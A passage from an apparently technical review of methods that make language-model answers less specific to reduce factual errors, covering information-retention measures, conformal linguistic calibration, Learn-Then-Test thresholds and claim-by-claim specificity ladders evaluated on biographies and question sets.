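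- "born in London" scores 1 − log(20,313) ÷ log(12,352,844) = 0.39
- "born in England" scores 1 − log(135,340) ÷ log(12,352,844) = 0.28

The entity-count measure is the surprise of a claim about a randomly chosen person, divided by the surprise of a claim that fits only one person. A person picked at random from Wikidata has a 1 in 608 chance of having been born in London, so that claim carries 9.2 bits of surprise. A claim that fits only one person in the whole database carries 23.6 bits, so the London claim scores 39%.

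This makes it possible to compare losses across different kinds of claims. If birthdays are spread evenly over the year, replacing a full birth date with the year makes 365 times as many people fit, a loss of 0.36. Replacing the year with the decade loses about 0.14, and replacing London with England loses 0.12. Dropping the day and month is by far the largest loss of the three, although few readers of a biography would miss them.

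Goren and colleagues add up the scores of all the distinct claims in a text. They calculate retained information by dividing the total after coarsening by the total before. Two features of this sum make it harder to interpret.

The original information total includes false claims. The biography of George Cukor kept only 17.92% of its information, but much of what it lost was misinformation. About 70% of its original claims were unsupported, so deleting only those would have left about 30% if every claim had carried the same amount of information.

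Overlapping claims can also count twice. If a text states that Turing was born in London and that he was born in England, and both claims remain after duplicates are removed, they add 0.67 to the total, even though the first already implies the second. Core would keep only one of them.

The measure also works only when there is something to count. Goren and colleagues tried their coarsening method on a request for advice about a friend who had stopped replying after an argument. At a high threshold, the answer included the sentence "Your friend might be experiencing something or be in a particular state." That sentence is obviously vacuous, but no database can provide a count to prove it. The paper gives such examples without measuring how much information they contain.

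### One birthplace on three scales

The simplest way to account for lost detail is to give every coarsened claim the same credit, such as 0.6 of a full claim. The table compares this with GRANOLA's rank weights, which shrink with each level of the answer key, and with the entity-count measure. In this example, the key lists London, then England, then Earth as a deliberately trivial third level.

| Turing's birthplace | Rank weight, λ = 0.5 | Fixed weight | Entity count | Entity count relative to London |
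|---|---|---|---|---|
| London | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.39 | 1.00 |
| England | 0.61 | 0.60 | 0.28 | 0.70 |
| Earth | 0.37 | 0.60 | 0.00 | 0.00 |

The scales give similar credit to "England" but very different credit to "Earth". The fixed weight gives both answers the same credit, so a system could replace every doubtful claim with a truism and keep 60% of its credit. The rank weight still gives a vacuous answer more than a third of the credit, so GRANOLA depends on keeping such answers out of its answer keys. Only the entity count gives "Earth" zero credit without anyone having to decide that it is trivial.

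The scales also respond differently to the number of levels. Adding "southern England" between London and England in the key lowers England's rank weight from 0.61 to 0.37, although the answer is no less informative than before. England's score on the entity-count scale is 0.28 with or without the extra level. GRANOLA's key for the birthplace of Fiona Lewis lists Westcliff-on-Sea, Essex and England, so England is third and gets the lower rank weight.

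Ellinger and Groh use a relative of the entity count that measures places in cities and dates in years:

gain = log(uncertainty before ÷ uncertainty after) ÷ log(uncertainty before ÷ uncertainty at the finest level)

Before a question about a place is answered, any of the 1,092 cities in the data is possible. Knowing the continent leaves about 307 on average, knowing the country leaves 32, and knowing the region leaves about 4. A correct continent therefore scores 0.18, a country 0.51, a region 0.80 and a city 1. These scores use averages for each level, so a small country scores the same as a large one. The score also depends on how the system classifies a place, so England would score 0.51 as a country and 0.80 as a region.

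The two count-based measures give different values for a country relative to a city, 0.70 for England and 0.51 for the average country, partly because Ellinger and Groh count cities and Goren and colleagues count people. London is only one English city, but Wikidata lists about one in seven people born in England as born in London. Naming London therefore narrows down the people much less than the cities.

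In *Granuscore*, Ellinger, Fichtl and colleagues (2026) try to measure how coarse a phrase is without using answer keys or counts. Their system places the phrase in a mathematical space where general concepts lie near the center and specific ones farther out. It then compares the phrase with 999 reference points and produces a score from 0 to 100, where higher means coarser. "Tony Hawk was born in San Diego" scores 29. Replacing "San Diego" with "California" raises the score to 40, and replacing it with "the United States" raises it to 55.

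On GRANOLA's answer keys, Granuscore correctly ordered two answers to the same question by specificity 89% of the time, and all of a question's answers 74% of the time. It needs no reference answer, so it can score text on any subject. But the score is a percentile, so the difference between 40 and 55 doesn't correspond to a fixed amount of information. It is also an average over the phrases in a sentence, so replacing "Tony Hawk" with "a skateboarder" in the last example raises the score from 55 to 75, although the birthplace is the same.

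### What the asker knows and needs

One objection to all these scores is that an answer's value depends on what the person asking already knows and what they want to find out.

Measures based on surprise can account for what the asker already knows by including it in the background H. To someone who knows only that Turing was a person, "born in England" gives 6.5 bits of information and "born in London" gives 9.2. To someone who already knows he was born in England, the first answer gives no information and the second gives 2.7 bits. Core also allows this adjustment, since its users can write their own list of bleached claims.

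Ellinger and Groh's score can make coarse answers look better than they are because it has a fixed starting point. It starts from a thousand-year span, so a correct century earns 0.18 and a correct decade 0.36. If the same formula started from the century, for a reader who already knows it, the century would earn 0 and the decade 0.22. The entity-count measure also has a fixed starting point, the set of all people in Wikidata.

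Differences in what readers need are harder to account for. For a librarian who shelves biographies by country of birth, "England" is as good an answer as "London", while "Europe" is nearly useless. All three scales in the table penalize "England" for leaving out detail the librarian doesn't need. For a local historian collecting the birthplaces of famous Londoners, "England" would be almost worthless, but the same scales would give it 60–70% of the credit.

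Dorst and Mandelkern's theory of guessing suggests measuring an answer against the possibilities that the question distinguishes. If the librarian wants to know which country, the possibilities are countries, and "London" and "England" rule out the same ones. An answer key could do something similar by listing both on its first level. But someone has to work out the asker's purpose, which the wording of a question often doesn't reveal. For example, either the librarian or the historian could ask "Where was Turing born?"

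Core includes a rough version of this idea. It can multiply a claim's weight by a relevance score, which is 1 if a language model judges the original sentence relevant to the prompt and 0 otherwise. This removes irrelevant claims but doesn't measure whether a relevant claim is specific enough. Ellinger and Groh list their method's failure to account for context as a limitation. Goren and colleagues say that uses such as medical or legal writing need their own definitions of retained information, and they designed their method so that others can substitute one.

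A universal score is still useful for comparing methods, since the same distortions apply to all of them, but it is a poor guide to how far a system should coarsen a given answer for a given person.

### Answers anyone could guess

A correct coarse answer doesn't prove that the model knows anything about the subject. For example, "Russia" is a good guess for the birthplace of someone with a Russian-sounding name, and a model can make that guess even if the name never appeared in its training data.

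Ellinger and Groh's smallest model, LFM2.5-1.2B, originally answered that Jean Racine wrote *Henriade*. After training, it answered "a French author", which is correct because Voltaire wrote it. The researchers list this as a success, and the new answer is better than a false name. But the title is French, so the model could have inferred the author's nationality without knowing anything else about the book.

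GRANOLA's test for triviality doesn't catch such answers, because it removes the name that makes them easy to guess. "Russia" is hard to guess from "Where was [X] born?", so it counts as informative. The other measures have the same flaw, since the entity count removes the subject before counting and *Conformal Linguistic Calibration* replaces it with "PersonX". Keeping the name would give the estimator the hint, but the estimate would then also depend on what the estimator has memorized about the person.

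How much this matters depends on what the score is for. A reader who wants to know where someone was born learns as much from a model's correct guess as from a fact it remembered, unless the reader could have made the same guess. If 80% of people with a certain name were born in Russia, learning that one of them was born there gives about 0.3 bits of information to a reader who recognizes the name as typically Russian, and considerably more to one who doesn't.

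The objection is more serious when coarse answers are used as evidence of a model's knowledge. In Yona and colleagues' tests, for example, some of the models' correct coarse answers about obscure subjects could be inferences from the subjects' names. The share is unknown, but it would be highest for questions about nationality and birthplace.

Invented names could help measure whether a coarser claim reflects knowledge about a person. Srinivas and colleagues point out that a generic statement about an invented person can still follow from the context, although no specific statement can be correct. If a model answers "Russia" as readily for invented Russian names as for real ones, its answers about the real people are weak evidence of knowledge. A test would have to match real and invented names carefully, since they differ in other ways too.

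### Comparing the scores with human judgment

Goren and colleagues checked their Wikidata counts against other estimates. For 500 claims, an AI agent using GPT-6 Astra searched the web and estimated the same two numbers, how many people or things fit the claim and how many there were in total. One human annotator did the same for 100 of the claims. The researchers then put all the estimates into the same formula.

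| | Wikidata against AI agent | Wikidata against human | AI agent against human |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scores within 0.05 of each other | 51% | 50% | 100% |
| Average difference | 0.135 | 0.113 | 0.003 |
| Correlation | 0.75 | 0.80 | 0.9998 |

The correlations are high enough for comparing whole texts, especially since the errors went in both directions and partly cancel out. The measure is much less reliable for a single claim. Its score differs from the human's by 0.113 on average, about the same as the difference between the scores for "born in London" and "born in England". For a claim about a person, an error of that size makes the count wrong by a factor of about six. Steps on the same ladder may share some of this error, in which case their order would be more reliable than their individual scores.

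The agent's and the human's estimates match almost perfectly, which is surprising for independent guesses at numbers that are often hard to find. They may have relied on the same web pages, which would make the human's estimates a weaker check than a second opinion normally is. The exercise also tested only the counts. Nobody asked the annotator how informative a claim seemed, so we don't know whether the formula matches people's sense of informativeness.

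People don't always agree on which of two answers is more specific. Ellinger and Groh had two annotators compare 200 pairs of answers. The annotators chose the same label for 68% of the pairs, which is 0.55 on a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect. After the annotators settled their disagreements, the researchers compared the final labels with automatic methods. GPT-6 Luna reached 0.62 on all 200 pairs. On the 162 pairs that the annotators could put in order, Granuscore reached 0.26, a plain word count 0.38, and the two combined 0.48. Most examples of coarsening use dates and places, which are unusually easy to order.

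Goren and colleagues also tested whether coarsened answers are more useful overall. They took 100 pairs of original and coarsened responses and hid which was which. GPT-5.6 Sol judged each pair three times, from the point of view of the person who had asked the question, and could consult up to two web sources to check facts. By majority vote, the coarsened response won 58 times and the original 21 times, with 21 ties. The result varied greatly with the model that had written the responses:

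| Model that wrote the responses | Coarsened preferred | Tie | Original preferred |
|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-120b | 18 | 2 | 0 |
| gpt-oss-20b | 15 | 4 | 1 |
| Qwen3-30B Thinking | 12 | 3 | 5 |
| Qwen3-4B Thinking | 10 | 7 | 3 |
| GPT-5.2 | 3 | 5 | 12 |

GPT-5.2 was the strongest model in the study, and its biographies contained far fewer errors than those of the other models. In many of the pairs where its original response won, the judges found both versions about equally correct, so coarsening had removed detail without removing errors. This explanation is plausible, though twenty pairs is a small sample. It suggests that newer models with even lower error rates would benefit less from coarsening everything below a fixed threshold. They would need confidence scores accurate enough to pick out the few wrong claims.

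These preferences came mostly from AI judges. One human judged 30 of the pairs and agreed with the AI majority on 25, which is reasonable support but doesn't show how a range of readers would react. The AI judges could also look up facts, which most readers won't do. Zhang and Schwarz, and Yaniv and Foster, found a preference for precision, so a reader who can't tell which dates in a biography are false might well prefer the version with the false dates.

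## Rewriting an answer to cover what the model might have said, 2025

DRAG gives the most specific answer that all of a model's samples share. *Conformal Linguistic Calibration*, which Jiang and colleagues presented at the NeurIPS conference in 2025, makes the required level of agreement adjustable. The system picks a set of answers that includes, say, 60% of the samples and writes one claim that fits every answer in the set.

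The idea is close to Carnap and Bar-Hillel's. A claim stands for the set of possible situations in which it is true, and a vaguer claim stands for a larger set. "I don't know" stands for every possible situation, so abstention is the limiting case of vagueness. In the paper's example, a model wrongly leans toward Los Angeles as the largest US city. It could hedge ("possibly Los Angeles"), abstain, or say "a coastal city". The last answer is true of both New York, the largest by population, and Sitka, Alaska, the largest by area, but it is little help to someone who wants the city's name.

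Mohri and Hashimoto start from a statement and ask which answers would make it true, whereas Jiang and colleagues start from a set of answers and look for a statement that fits it. Jiang and colleagues can therefore make an answer less specific even when it contains only one fact and deleting that fact would leave nothing.

### From 100 samples to one claim

The system works in five steps:

1. Llama 3 8B, a small open model from 2024, answers the same question 100 times.
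2. A language model lists the distinct answers, treating "NYC" and "New York City" as one. The system then counts how many samples belong to each.
3. Starting from the most frequent answer, the system adds other answers until the set holds 20% of the samples, then 30%, and so on up to 100%. Each set contains the one before.
4. For each set, GPT-4o writes a claim that should be true of every answer in the set and false of every sampled answer outside it.
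5. Questions with known answers determine how large a set the system should use.

In the third step, Jiang and colleagues add the nearest answer rather than the next most frequent one. If the most frequent answer to "When did Brexit happen?" is 2020, they add 2019 next, even if 2016 appears in more samples.

Some invented counts show why. Suppose 45 samples give the year 2020, 30 give 2016, 15 give 2019, 6 give 2018 and 4 give 2017. By frequency, the second set would be 2016 and 2020. It is hard to find a natural description that fits both years and none in between, though "in a leap year" does. By nearness, the second set is 2019 and 2020, which is easy to describe. The drawback is a larger set. Covering 70 samples takes all four years from 2017 to 2020, while the two most frequent years would cover 75.

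A language model also determines which answers are similar, because the usual numerical measures of similarity work poorly for dates, places and quantities. The prompt's worked example starts from the poet W. B. Yeats and adds Agatha Christie before Benjamin Franklin or Napoleon because she was also a writer. Similarity has no fixed meaning here, so grouping by nationality or century would have produced different sets and therefore different claims.

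### An imaginary respondent who may be wrong

The fourth step is difficult because many of the sampled answers are false, and GPT-4o can often detect this. When the researchers presented the answers as facts to summarize, the model tended to leave out the false ones, so the claim did not cover all the sampled answers.

They solved this by describing, in the prompt, a person who doesn't know the answer but believes some answers could be right and others are definitely wrong. They asked the model to summarize this person's belief as a vaguer claim, without correcting it. In the prompt's example, the person thinks the best footballer of all time is Pelé, Maradona or Messi, but not Ronaldo, Zidane or Cruyff, and the summary is that the best player comes from South America.

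GPT-4o's own knowledge could also inflate the small model's score. GPT-4o receives the question along with the sampled answers, and several descriptions usually fit a set of answers, so it could use that knowledge to choose one that also fits the true answer. The prompt discourages this, but the paper doesn't measure how often it happens.

One of the researchers checked by hand whether the claims fitted their intended sets of answers. The check covered 53 SimpleQA claims (the appendix says 50) about dates, numbers, places, people and other subjects. For each claim, the researcher picked out the sampled answers that fitted it. Of the answers picked, 81% belonged to the intended set, and 91% of the answers in the intended sets were picked. So about one in five answers that fitted a claim should have been excluded, which only makes the claim vaguer than intended. About one in eleven answers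 in the intended sets didn't fit the claim. This error is worse, because the claim can then be false even when the set contains the correct answer.

The checker had dropped two further claims as too subjective to judge. One depended on whether a name belonged to a famous chemist, the other on whether a surname was "traditional". A reader given those claims as answers would also have had trouble judging them.

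### Choosing the set size with Learn-Then-Test

GPT-4o writes each claim separately, so the claim for a larger set may be false even when the claim for a smaller set is true. For example, it might write "a city in Ukraine" for the smaller set and "one of the biggest cities in Ukraine or Belarus" for the larger one. If the person was born in a small Ukrainian city, only the first claim is true. The error rate can therefore rise as answers get vaguer, which violates an assumption of simpler conformal methods for choosing a threshold.

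Learn-Then-Test, a method from 2021, doesn't need that assumption. It treats every possible threshold as a separate hypothesis to test. For each threshold from 1 to 100:

1. Answer the calibration questions with the claim for the smallest set that holds at least that many samples, and record the share of errors.
2. Suppose that the true error rate at this threshold is above the operator's limit. Calculate how likely it would then be to see so few errors.
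3. If that is very unlikely, accept the threshold as safe.

The operator can then use the lowest safe threshold, which gives the most specific claims. With n calibration questions, a simple and slightly cautious version of the second step is

p = exp(−2n × gap²)

where the gap is the distance between the limit and the observed error rate. Half of SimpleQA is 2,163 questions. With an error limit of 60%, an observed rate of 57% gives p = 0.02, while 59% gives p = 0.65. The first would pass a test at the usual 5% level and the second would not.

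Testing 100 thresholds makes it more likely that one will pass by luck, so the method also has to correct for the number of tests. The crudest correction divides the 5% by 100, and a threshold then passes only if its observed error rate is below about 55.8%. *Answer Only as Precisely as Justified*, which names the work of Jiang and colleagues among its closest predecessors, also places an upper bound on the error rate, but it picks the best of many threshold pairs on the same data without such a correction. The paper therefore describes the result as a conservative rule and not a full guarantee.

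The guarantee also differs from Mohri and Hashimoto's, which holds on average over all the calibration sets an operator might have drawn. With Learn-Then-Test, the threshold selected using the operator's actual calibration set has an error rate below the limit with a chosen probability, such as 95%. The drawback is that sometimes no threshold passes, and then the method can't be used at that limit.

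Systems that either answer or abstain face a similar problem, because giving one more answer lowers the error rate if that answer is right and raises it if it is wrong. *Asymptotic Risk Calibration for Selective Question Answering* (2026) addresses this with a lighter method, but its theory relies on large amounts of calibration data.

### Results against abstention

Jiang and colleagues tested the system on SimpleQA and on the questions in Natural Questions that have short answers other than yes or no. According to an earlier version of the paper, they split each dataset in half, calibrated on one half and tested on the other. The error limits on SimpleQA ranged from 55% to 95%, so the guaranteed minimum accuracy ranged from 5% to 45%. Accuracy on the test half met these minimums and stayed close to them.

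Those numbers are low for a guarantee. Judging by the scale of the paper's charts, even the vaguest claims were true only about half the time on SimpleQA and about 70% of the time on Natural Questions. SimpleQA is hard for an 8-billion-parameter model, and the correct answer may often be missing from the samples. *Beyond Surface Statistics* (2026) notes the same limit for methods that return a list of sampled answers. It keeps questions with no correct sample in the calibration data because removing them would make the data unrepresentative.

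More samples would help a little. Jiang and colleagues found an average of 8.7 distinct answers with 20 samples per question, 17.8 with 60, and 24.5 with 100. Between 60 and 100, roughly one in six samples gave a new answer. A claim in words has an advantage over a list because "in Ukraine" also covers cities that the model never named.

The comparison with abstention used the same 100 samples. The abstaining system gave its most frequent answer if that answer appeared in enough samples, and otherwise gave no answer. On SimpleQA, the vaguer claims were true far more often than the answers the abstaining system still gave. On Natural Questions, accuracy rose steadily as the claims became vaguer, while abstaining more often didn't reliably improve it.

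This result depends on how the researchers paired the two systems. They compared abstaining on 60% of questions with giving claims that cover 60% of the samples on average, and did the same at other percentages. Because one figure is a share of questions and the other a share of samples, matching them does not ensure that the two systems are equally useful to the person asking. A fairer test would compare the systems when both retain the same amount of information.

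### How an 8B model "outperformed" GPT-4o

The paper claims that a small model can be more factual than GPT-4o on SimpleQA by answering less specifically. GPT-4o scored 38.2% on that test, and the vaguest claims from Llama's samples scored higher.

The two figures come from different grading rules. The 38.2% comes from SimpleQA's ordinary rules, which give no credit for a vague answer. For the rewritten answers, Jiang and colleagues changed the grading prompt to accept any generalization of the reference answer. The new prompt accepts "Something" when the reference is "Lion", and "Somebody wrote it" for the author of *The Great Gatsby*, so a program that replied "something" to every question would also score higher than GPT-4o's 38.2%.

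The prompt also repeats a contradiction from SimpleQA about a question asking for the names of Obama's two children. It lists "Malia" as an example of an inconsistent answer, but later tells the grader to mark "Malia" consistent.

GPT-4o also wrote the vaguer claims, so the small model didn't achieve the result alone. A like-for-like comparison would make GPT-4o's own answers vaguer in the same way and grade both sets by the same rules, and GPT-4o would probably do better. The result shows that Llama's wrong answers often contain something true, as Yona and colleagues also found for PaLM 2's.

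### What the guarantee covers

The guarantee covers the share of answers that this lenient grader would accept, across questions like those used for calibration. It doesn't ensure that a particular answer would be accepted, that the claim follows from the model's original answer, or that the claim gives the asker any information.

Jiang and colleagues take the system's accuracy, which stays very close to the promised minimum, as evidence that it avoids trivially true answers. This doesn't follow, because a system that promised 45% accuracy could meet the target exactly by answering "someone" or "something" to 45% of questions and getting the rest wrong. Accuracy close to the minimum shows that the threshold isn't more cautious than it has to be. The informativeness scores, which fell gradually as the sets grew, are better evidence that the claims kept some content.

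Learn-Then-Test works with any measure of error, as the paper points out, so an operator could also count a vacuous claim as an error. The error rate would then fall at first as the claims got vaguer and rise again once they became empty. Learn-Then-Test could handle this because it doesn't require the error rate to fall steadily. To keep their comparison simple, the researchers chose a measure that doesn't account for vagueness.

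### "A major cultural and historical center"

The paper's example is a question about where the singer Pepi Litman was born. Llama's most frequent answer was Kiev, which is wrong. Rewriting the answer to cover a larger set of possible answers gave "a major cultural and historical center in central or eastern Ukraine", which is also wrong. Covering a still larger set gave "a major cultural and historical center of Ukraine", which the grader accepted.

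On a hand-built ladder of increasingly general answers, the step after "Kiev" would be "Ukraine". The system's claim includes that information but adds a description that happens to fit the sampled cities. That description could be false if the singer was born in a small town, and it also misleads the reader. Someone told that a singer was born in a major cultural and historical center of Ukraine would probably think first of Kiev, the answer the rewrite was meant to avoid.

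The instruction to exclude the remaining answers probably encourages such wording. If some samples name smaller Ukrainian towns, "Ukraine" would include them too, so the writer needs a phrase that covers only the big cities. Ladders for dates and places avoid such phrases by using levels that people already recognize.

### Asking for a vaguer answer directly

When Jiang and colleagues skipped the sampling and sorting and simply asked Llama 3 8B for claims vague enough to reach a given confidence, the rewrites quickly lost most of their information. The earlier version of the paper reports that the model tended to replace names with "someone" or "something" whatever the circumstances. It removed too much when the requested confidence was low and too little when it was high.

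An 8B model wrote the direct rewrites, though, while GPT-4o wrote the ones based on samples, so part of the difference may be because GPT-4o writes better.

Kirchhof, Füger and colleagues (2025) avoided this problem in *Self-reflective Uncertainties* by having the same model do both jobs. They wanted each model to describe the whole range of answers it might give, as in "most likely Paris, but it could be Toulouse". They scored each description, with lower scores being better, by having a second model fill in missing words in fresh answers and checking whether the description helped in the same way as a set of real samples.

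| Method | Qwen2.5 72B | Llama 3.1 70B | Gemma 3 27B |
|---|---|---|---|
| One ordinary answer | 91 | 92 | 100 |
| Asked to describe all possible answers | 94 | 92 | 113 |
| Asked to reason first, then describe them | 96 | 95 | 120 |
| Given 20 of its own samples to summarize | 84 | 87 | 96 |

Asking directly improved on a single ordinary answer for only two of 16 models, by one point each. Summarizing 20 samples improved on the single answer for 15 of the 16. Four models trained to reason at length showed the same pattern. When Qwen2.5 72B reasoned about its possible answers, it listed several options on 36% of all questions even though its samples agreed on one.

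These descriptions list candidates and don't coarsen them, so the study supports only the first half of the pipeline. It suggests that models of that generation couldn't report their own spread of answers without seeing samples, though this may be changing. Ellinger and Groh prompted four newer models to give the most specific answer they could rely on. For Gemma 4 31B, this raised accuracy on places from 59% to 65% and gave the best score of any method tested, including training. For Ministral 3 3B, the same prompt cut accuracy from 44% to 37%.

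### A rewriter that skips the sampling

Sampling 100 answers and running several further steps for every question takes a lot of computation, so Jiang and colleagues trained Llama 3 8B to imitate the result in one step. They used 3,770 examples of rewritten claims, 2,042 from SimpleQA and 1,728 from Natural Questions. Given a claim and a confidence level in words, from "would guess" to "certain", the trained model rewrites the claim to match that level.

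They tested it on claims from biographies, a kind of text not in the training data. After removing uninformative claims with Core, they checked the rest against Wikipedia. For all three trained versions, the share of supported claims rose with the requested confidence, staying between roughly 60% and 80%. The untrained model didn't follow the confidence levels consistently.

The model left the founding date of the United States unchanged at every level shown, which is what it should do with a well-known fact. Other examples are mixed. (One-Day Internationals are cricket matches, and a radif is a refrain in the poems known as ghazals.)

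| Original claim | "Somewhat confident" | "Confident" |
|---|---|---|
| Kadegaon is in the Kolhapur district | Unchanged | It is in a district of Maharashtra, India |
| Miguel Díaz was born on May 8, 1994 | He was born in 1994 | His birthday is not a common one |
| Carl Rackemann played 10 One-Day Internationals | The number is between 0 and 143 | The number is a positive integer |
| Tadashi Imai died in 1999 | He died between the 1960s and 2000 | The date is uncertain or not known |
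| Zia Fatehabadi used the radif in his ghazals | His use of it is traditional in classical Urdu poetry | The radif is traditional in classical Urdu ghazals |

Coarsening works as intended only in the first row. The claim about Rackemann's number of matches ends up vacuous, and the last claim about Fatehabadi no longer mentions him. The last claim about Imai doesn't follow from the original, and it would be false if any reference work gives the date. Another rewrite says that no information is available about the actor Tim Whitnall's birthdate and that "they" are unaware of it. "They" presumably refers to the imaginary respondent from the training data.

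The biography test measures how many claims Wikipedia supported but not how much information the rewritten claims kept, so it can't show how common such cases are. The formal guarantee covers the full pipeline on questions like the calibration questions, but not the trained model, which has only learned to imitate the pipeline's output.

### Training on what the samples share

Nobody seems to have repeated the full experiment with newer models. The closest later work on short answers is by Ellinger and Groh, who also turn repeated samples into training data but use fixed levels of detail for dates and places. For each question, they take 20 samples and find the most specific value that at least 16 share, such as the year when the samples give different days. They train the model to answer with that value, or with "I don't know" if the samples share too little. Their method has no calibration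 step and no guarantee, but it produces ordinary claims like "1879" or "Germany".

On dates, training raised their score, shown here multiplied by 100, for all four models:

| Model | Before training | After training | DRAG, 20 samples per answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| LFM2.5-1.2B | −74 | 3 | −36 |
| Ministral 3 3B | −24 | 30 | −33 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 20 | 38 | 36 |
| Gemma 4 31B | −3 | 16 | 20 |

The trained models matched DRAG with a twentieth of the sampling, since they need only one answer per question. The results were less even for places, where DRAG did better than training for three of the four models and training slightly lowered Gemma's score.

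Ellinger and Groh also tested the trained models on SimpleQA, whose answers mostly have no fixed levels of specificity. All four models coarsened more often when the original model had been less confident, as they should, but the smallest model's odds of coarsening were only 1.3 times as high on low-confidence questions as on high-confidence ones.

Training also made Gemma answer when it should have abstained. On types of questions left out of training, its accuracy rose from 25% to 36%, but the original model won more of the head-to-head comparisons. In 916 of its 1,103 wins, the original model had abstained and the trained model had given a wrong answer. Ellinger and Groh suspect that requiring agreement from only 16 of 20 samples encouraged this, but they didn't retrain with a stricter rule.

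## Coarsening long texts claim by claim, 2026

The methods of Jiang and colleagues and of Ellinger and Groh each make a single short answer less specific. A biography contains dozens of claims, so a system must choose a level of detail for each one and then turn the results back into readable text. Goren and colleagues built such a system, which they call selective abstraction. Huang, Xu and colleagues built a simpler one in *Answer Only as Precisely as Justified*, a workshop paper at the 2026 ICML machine-learning conference. Both groups compared coarsening doubtful claims with deleting them. Goren and colleagues found that coarsening worked substantially better, while Huang, Xu and colleagues found that it worked only very slightly better.

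### One ladder per doubtful claim

In Goren and colleagues' system, one language model does all the writing and scoring:

1. It answers the prompt as usual.
2. It splits the answer into atomic claims. Each has one subject and one fact about it, as in "Marie Curie was born in Warsaw, Poland".
3. It gives every claim a confidence score from 0 to 100, with a short explanation.
4. For each claim that scores below the threshold, it writes a specificity ladder and scores the rungs.
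5. The system selects the most specific rung that scores above the threshold. If no rung does, it omits the claim.
6. The model writes a new text from the selected claims.

The ladder prompt tells the model to generalize the detail it is least sure of, to change one detail per step, and to stop when another step would leave nothing informative. Curie's birthplace becomes Poland, then Europe, and the ladder ends there. The method also applies to claims about things other than dates and places. In 2023, Google's chatbot Bard wrongly stated in a demonstration that the James Webb Space Telescope had taken the first pictures of a planet outside the solar system. The coarser claim that the telescope had taken pictures of such planets would have been true.

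For biographies, the average ladder ranged from 3.3 less specific versions of a claim with Qwen3-4B, the smallest model tested, to 5.7 with gpt-oss-120b. Each ladder removes details in a single order, so a model that misidentifies the doubtful detail removes a correct one first.

To prevent vacuous claims, the model is instructed to end each ladder before it becomes trivial and to leave anything vague or tautological out of the new text. These instructions don't always work, as the description of George Cukor as an older adult shows. Forecasts are harder because a model has reason to doubt every claim in them. When Goren and colleagues asked gpt-oss-120b what social media will look like in 2035, it wrote several paragraphs about particular platforms. At a threshold of 95, the whole answer was "Users will meet online, where they will interact with software systems created by technology."

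### The area under the risk-coverage curve

Plotting risk against retained information at every threshold gives a risk-coverage curve, and the area under it summarizes a method's performance in one number. A smaller area is better because it means lower risk for the same amount of information. The figures below are invented.

| Information retained | Risk with deletion | Risk with coarsening |
|---|---|---|
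| 100% | 40% | 40% |
| 80% | 34% | 28% |
| 60% | 26% | 18% |

With deletion, the average risk is 37% over the upper half of this range and 30% over the lower half. With coarsening, it is 34% and 23%. Each half is 0.2 wide, so the area is 0.2 × 0.37 + 0.2 × 0.30 = 0.134 with deletion and 0.2 × 0.34 + 0.2 × 0.23 = 0.114 with coarsening. Coarsening therefore reduces the area by 15%, although it lowers the average risk by only 5 percentage points.

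The measure is biased toward coarsening over deletion, because risk is the share of remaining claims that are false. Suppose an answer has ten claims, three of them false, and a system doubts four claims, including two of the false ones. Deleting the four leaves six claims with one false, a risk of 17%. Replacing them with four true but vaguer claims leaves ten claims, with the same one false, a risk of 10%.

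### Gains over deletion and over free rewriting

Goren and colleagues tested five models on 183 biography prompts from Min and colleagues' test and on 76 prompts from LongFact, a collection of questions that need long answers on subjects such as astronomy and computer science. They compared ladders with two other methods that use a confidence threshold. Deletion removes every claim below the threshold. Free rewriting prompts the model to rewrite each of those claims without the uncertain parts, given the claim's confidence score. The table shows how much smaller the area was with ladders.

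| Model | Over deletion, biographies | Over deletion, LongFact | Over free rewriting, biographies | Over free rewriting, LongFact |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 35.61% | 10.65% | 17.28% | 13.62% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 26.26% | 20.40% | −0.36% | 7.59% |
| gpt-oss-20b | 16.81% | 13.95% | 11.31% | 12.19% |
| Qwen3-30B Thinking | 14.22% | 11.25% | 3.11% | 2.97% |
| Qwen3-4B Thinking | 10.47% | 9.93% | 4.34% | 5.06% |
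| Average | 20.68% | 13.24% | 7.13% | 8.28% |

Ladders did better than deletion for every model on both sets of prompts. GPT-5.2 had the largest percentage improvement, but its area was very small to begin with. On a scale where 100 would mean that every claim was wrong at every threshold, its area for biographies fell from 11.6 to 7.5, while gpt-oss-120b's fell from 60.4 to 44.6. In absolute terms, GPT-5.2 improved the least of the five models on both sets. It was also the only model whose original responses the AI judges usually preferred to the coarsened ones.

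An AI agent searched Wikipedia to decide which claims were supported. Goren and colleagues checked 500 of its verdicts by hand and found that about 8% of the claims it had marked as supported were unsupported, and that it had missed about 10% of the supported claims. Errors of this size matter little for gpt-oss-120b, because most of its biographical claims were unsupported, but they could account for much of GPT-5.2's measured risk. The agent may also find broader claims easier to confirm, which would make coarsening look better than it is.

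The advantage over free rewriting is smaller and less consistent. For gpt-oss-120b on biographies, the two methods were effectively tied, with a difference of −0.36% and a confidence interval from −2.10% to 2.39%. The reported gain of 11.31% for gpt-oss-20b lies outside its confidence interval of 16.38% to 22.96%, so at least one of those figures is probably wrong. All the intervals are also likely to be too narrow, because Goren and colleagues resampled individual claims, and claims from the same answer tend to be right or wrong together.

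The percentages in the two halves of the table can't be subtracted from each other, because each comparison covers only the amounts of retained information that both methods reach, and free rewriting seems to reach a much narrower range. In free rewriting, a stricter threshold can make the model rewrite more claims, but it can't make an already rewritten claim vaguer. A ladder lets the operator control how vague claims become, a practical advantage that the percentages don't measure.

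Goren and colleagues also tried simpler methods that each produce one result, and compared their risk with that of the ladders at the same amount of retained information. Asking the model to answer at a level of detail that fits its uncertainty led to risk 12.0 percentage points higher than the ladders on biographies and 9.6 points higher on LongFact. Asking it to revise its whole answer once led to risk 11.2 and 4.5 points higher. The one exception was gpt-oss-20b on LongFact, where a single revision had 1.9 points lower risk than the ladders. For GPT-5.2 on LongFact, the difference was only 0.04 points. DRAG, with five samples per prompt, did worse than both methods on average, with risk 16.2 points higher than the ladders on biographies and 26.1 points higher on LongFact.

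Putting the threshold into the prompt didn't work either. The researchers told two models to include only information they were at least 10%, 50% or 90% confident about in 36 biographies. The three versions had similar risk and amounts of information, so the models weren't adjusting their answers to the threshold.

### Choosing a confidence score

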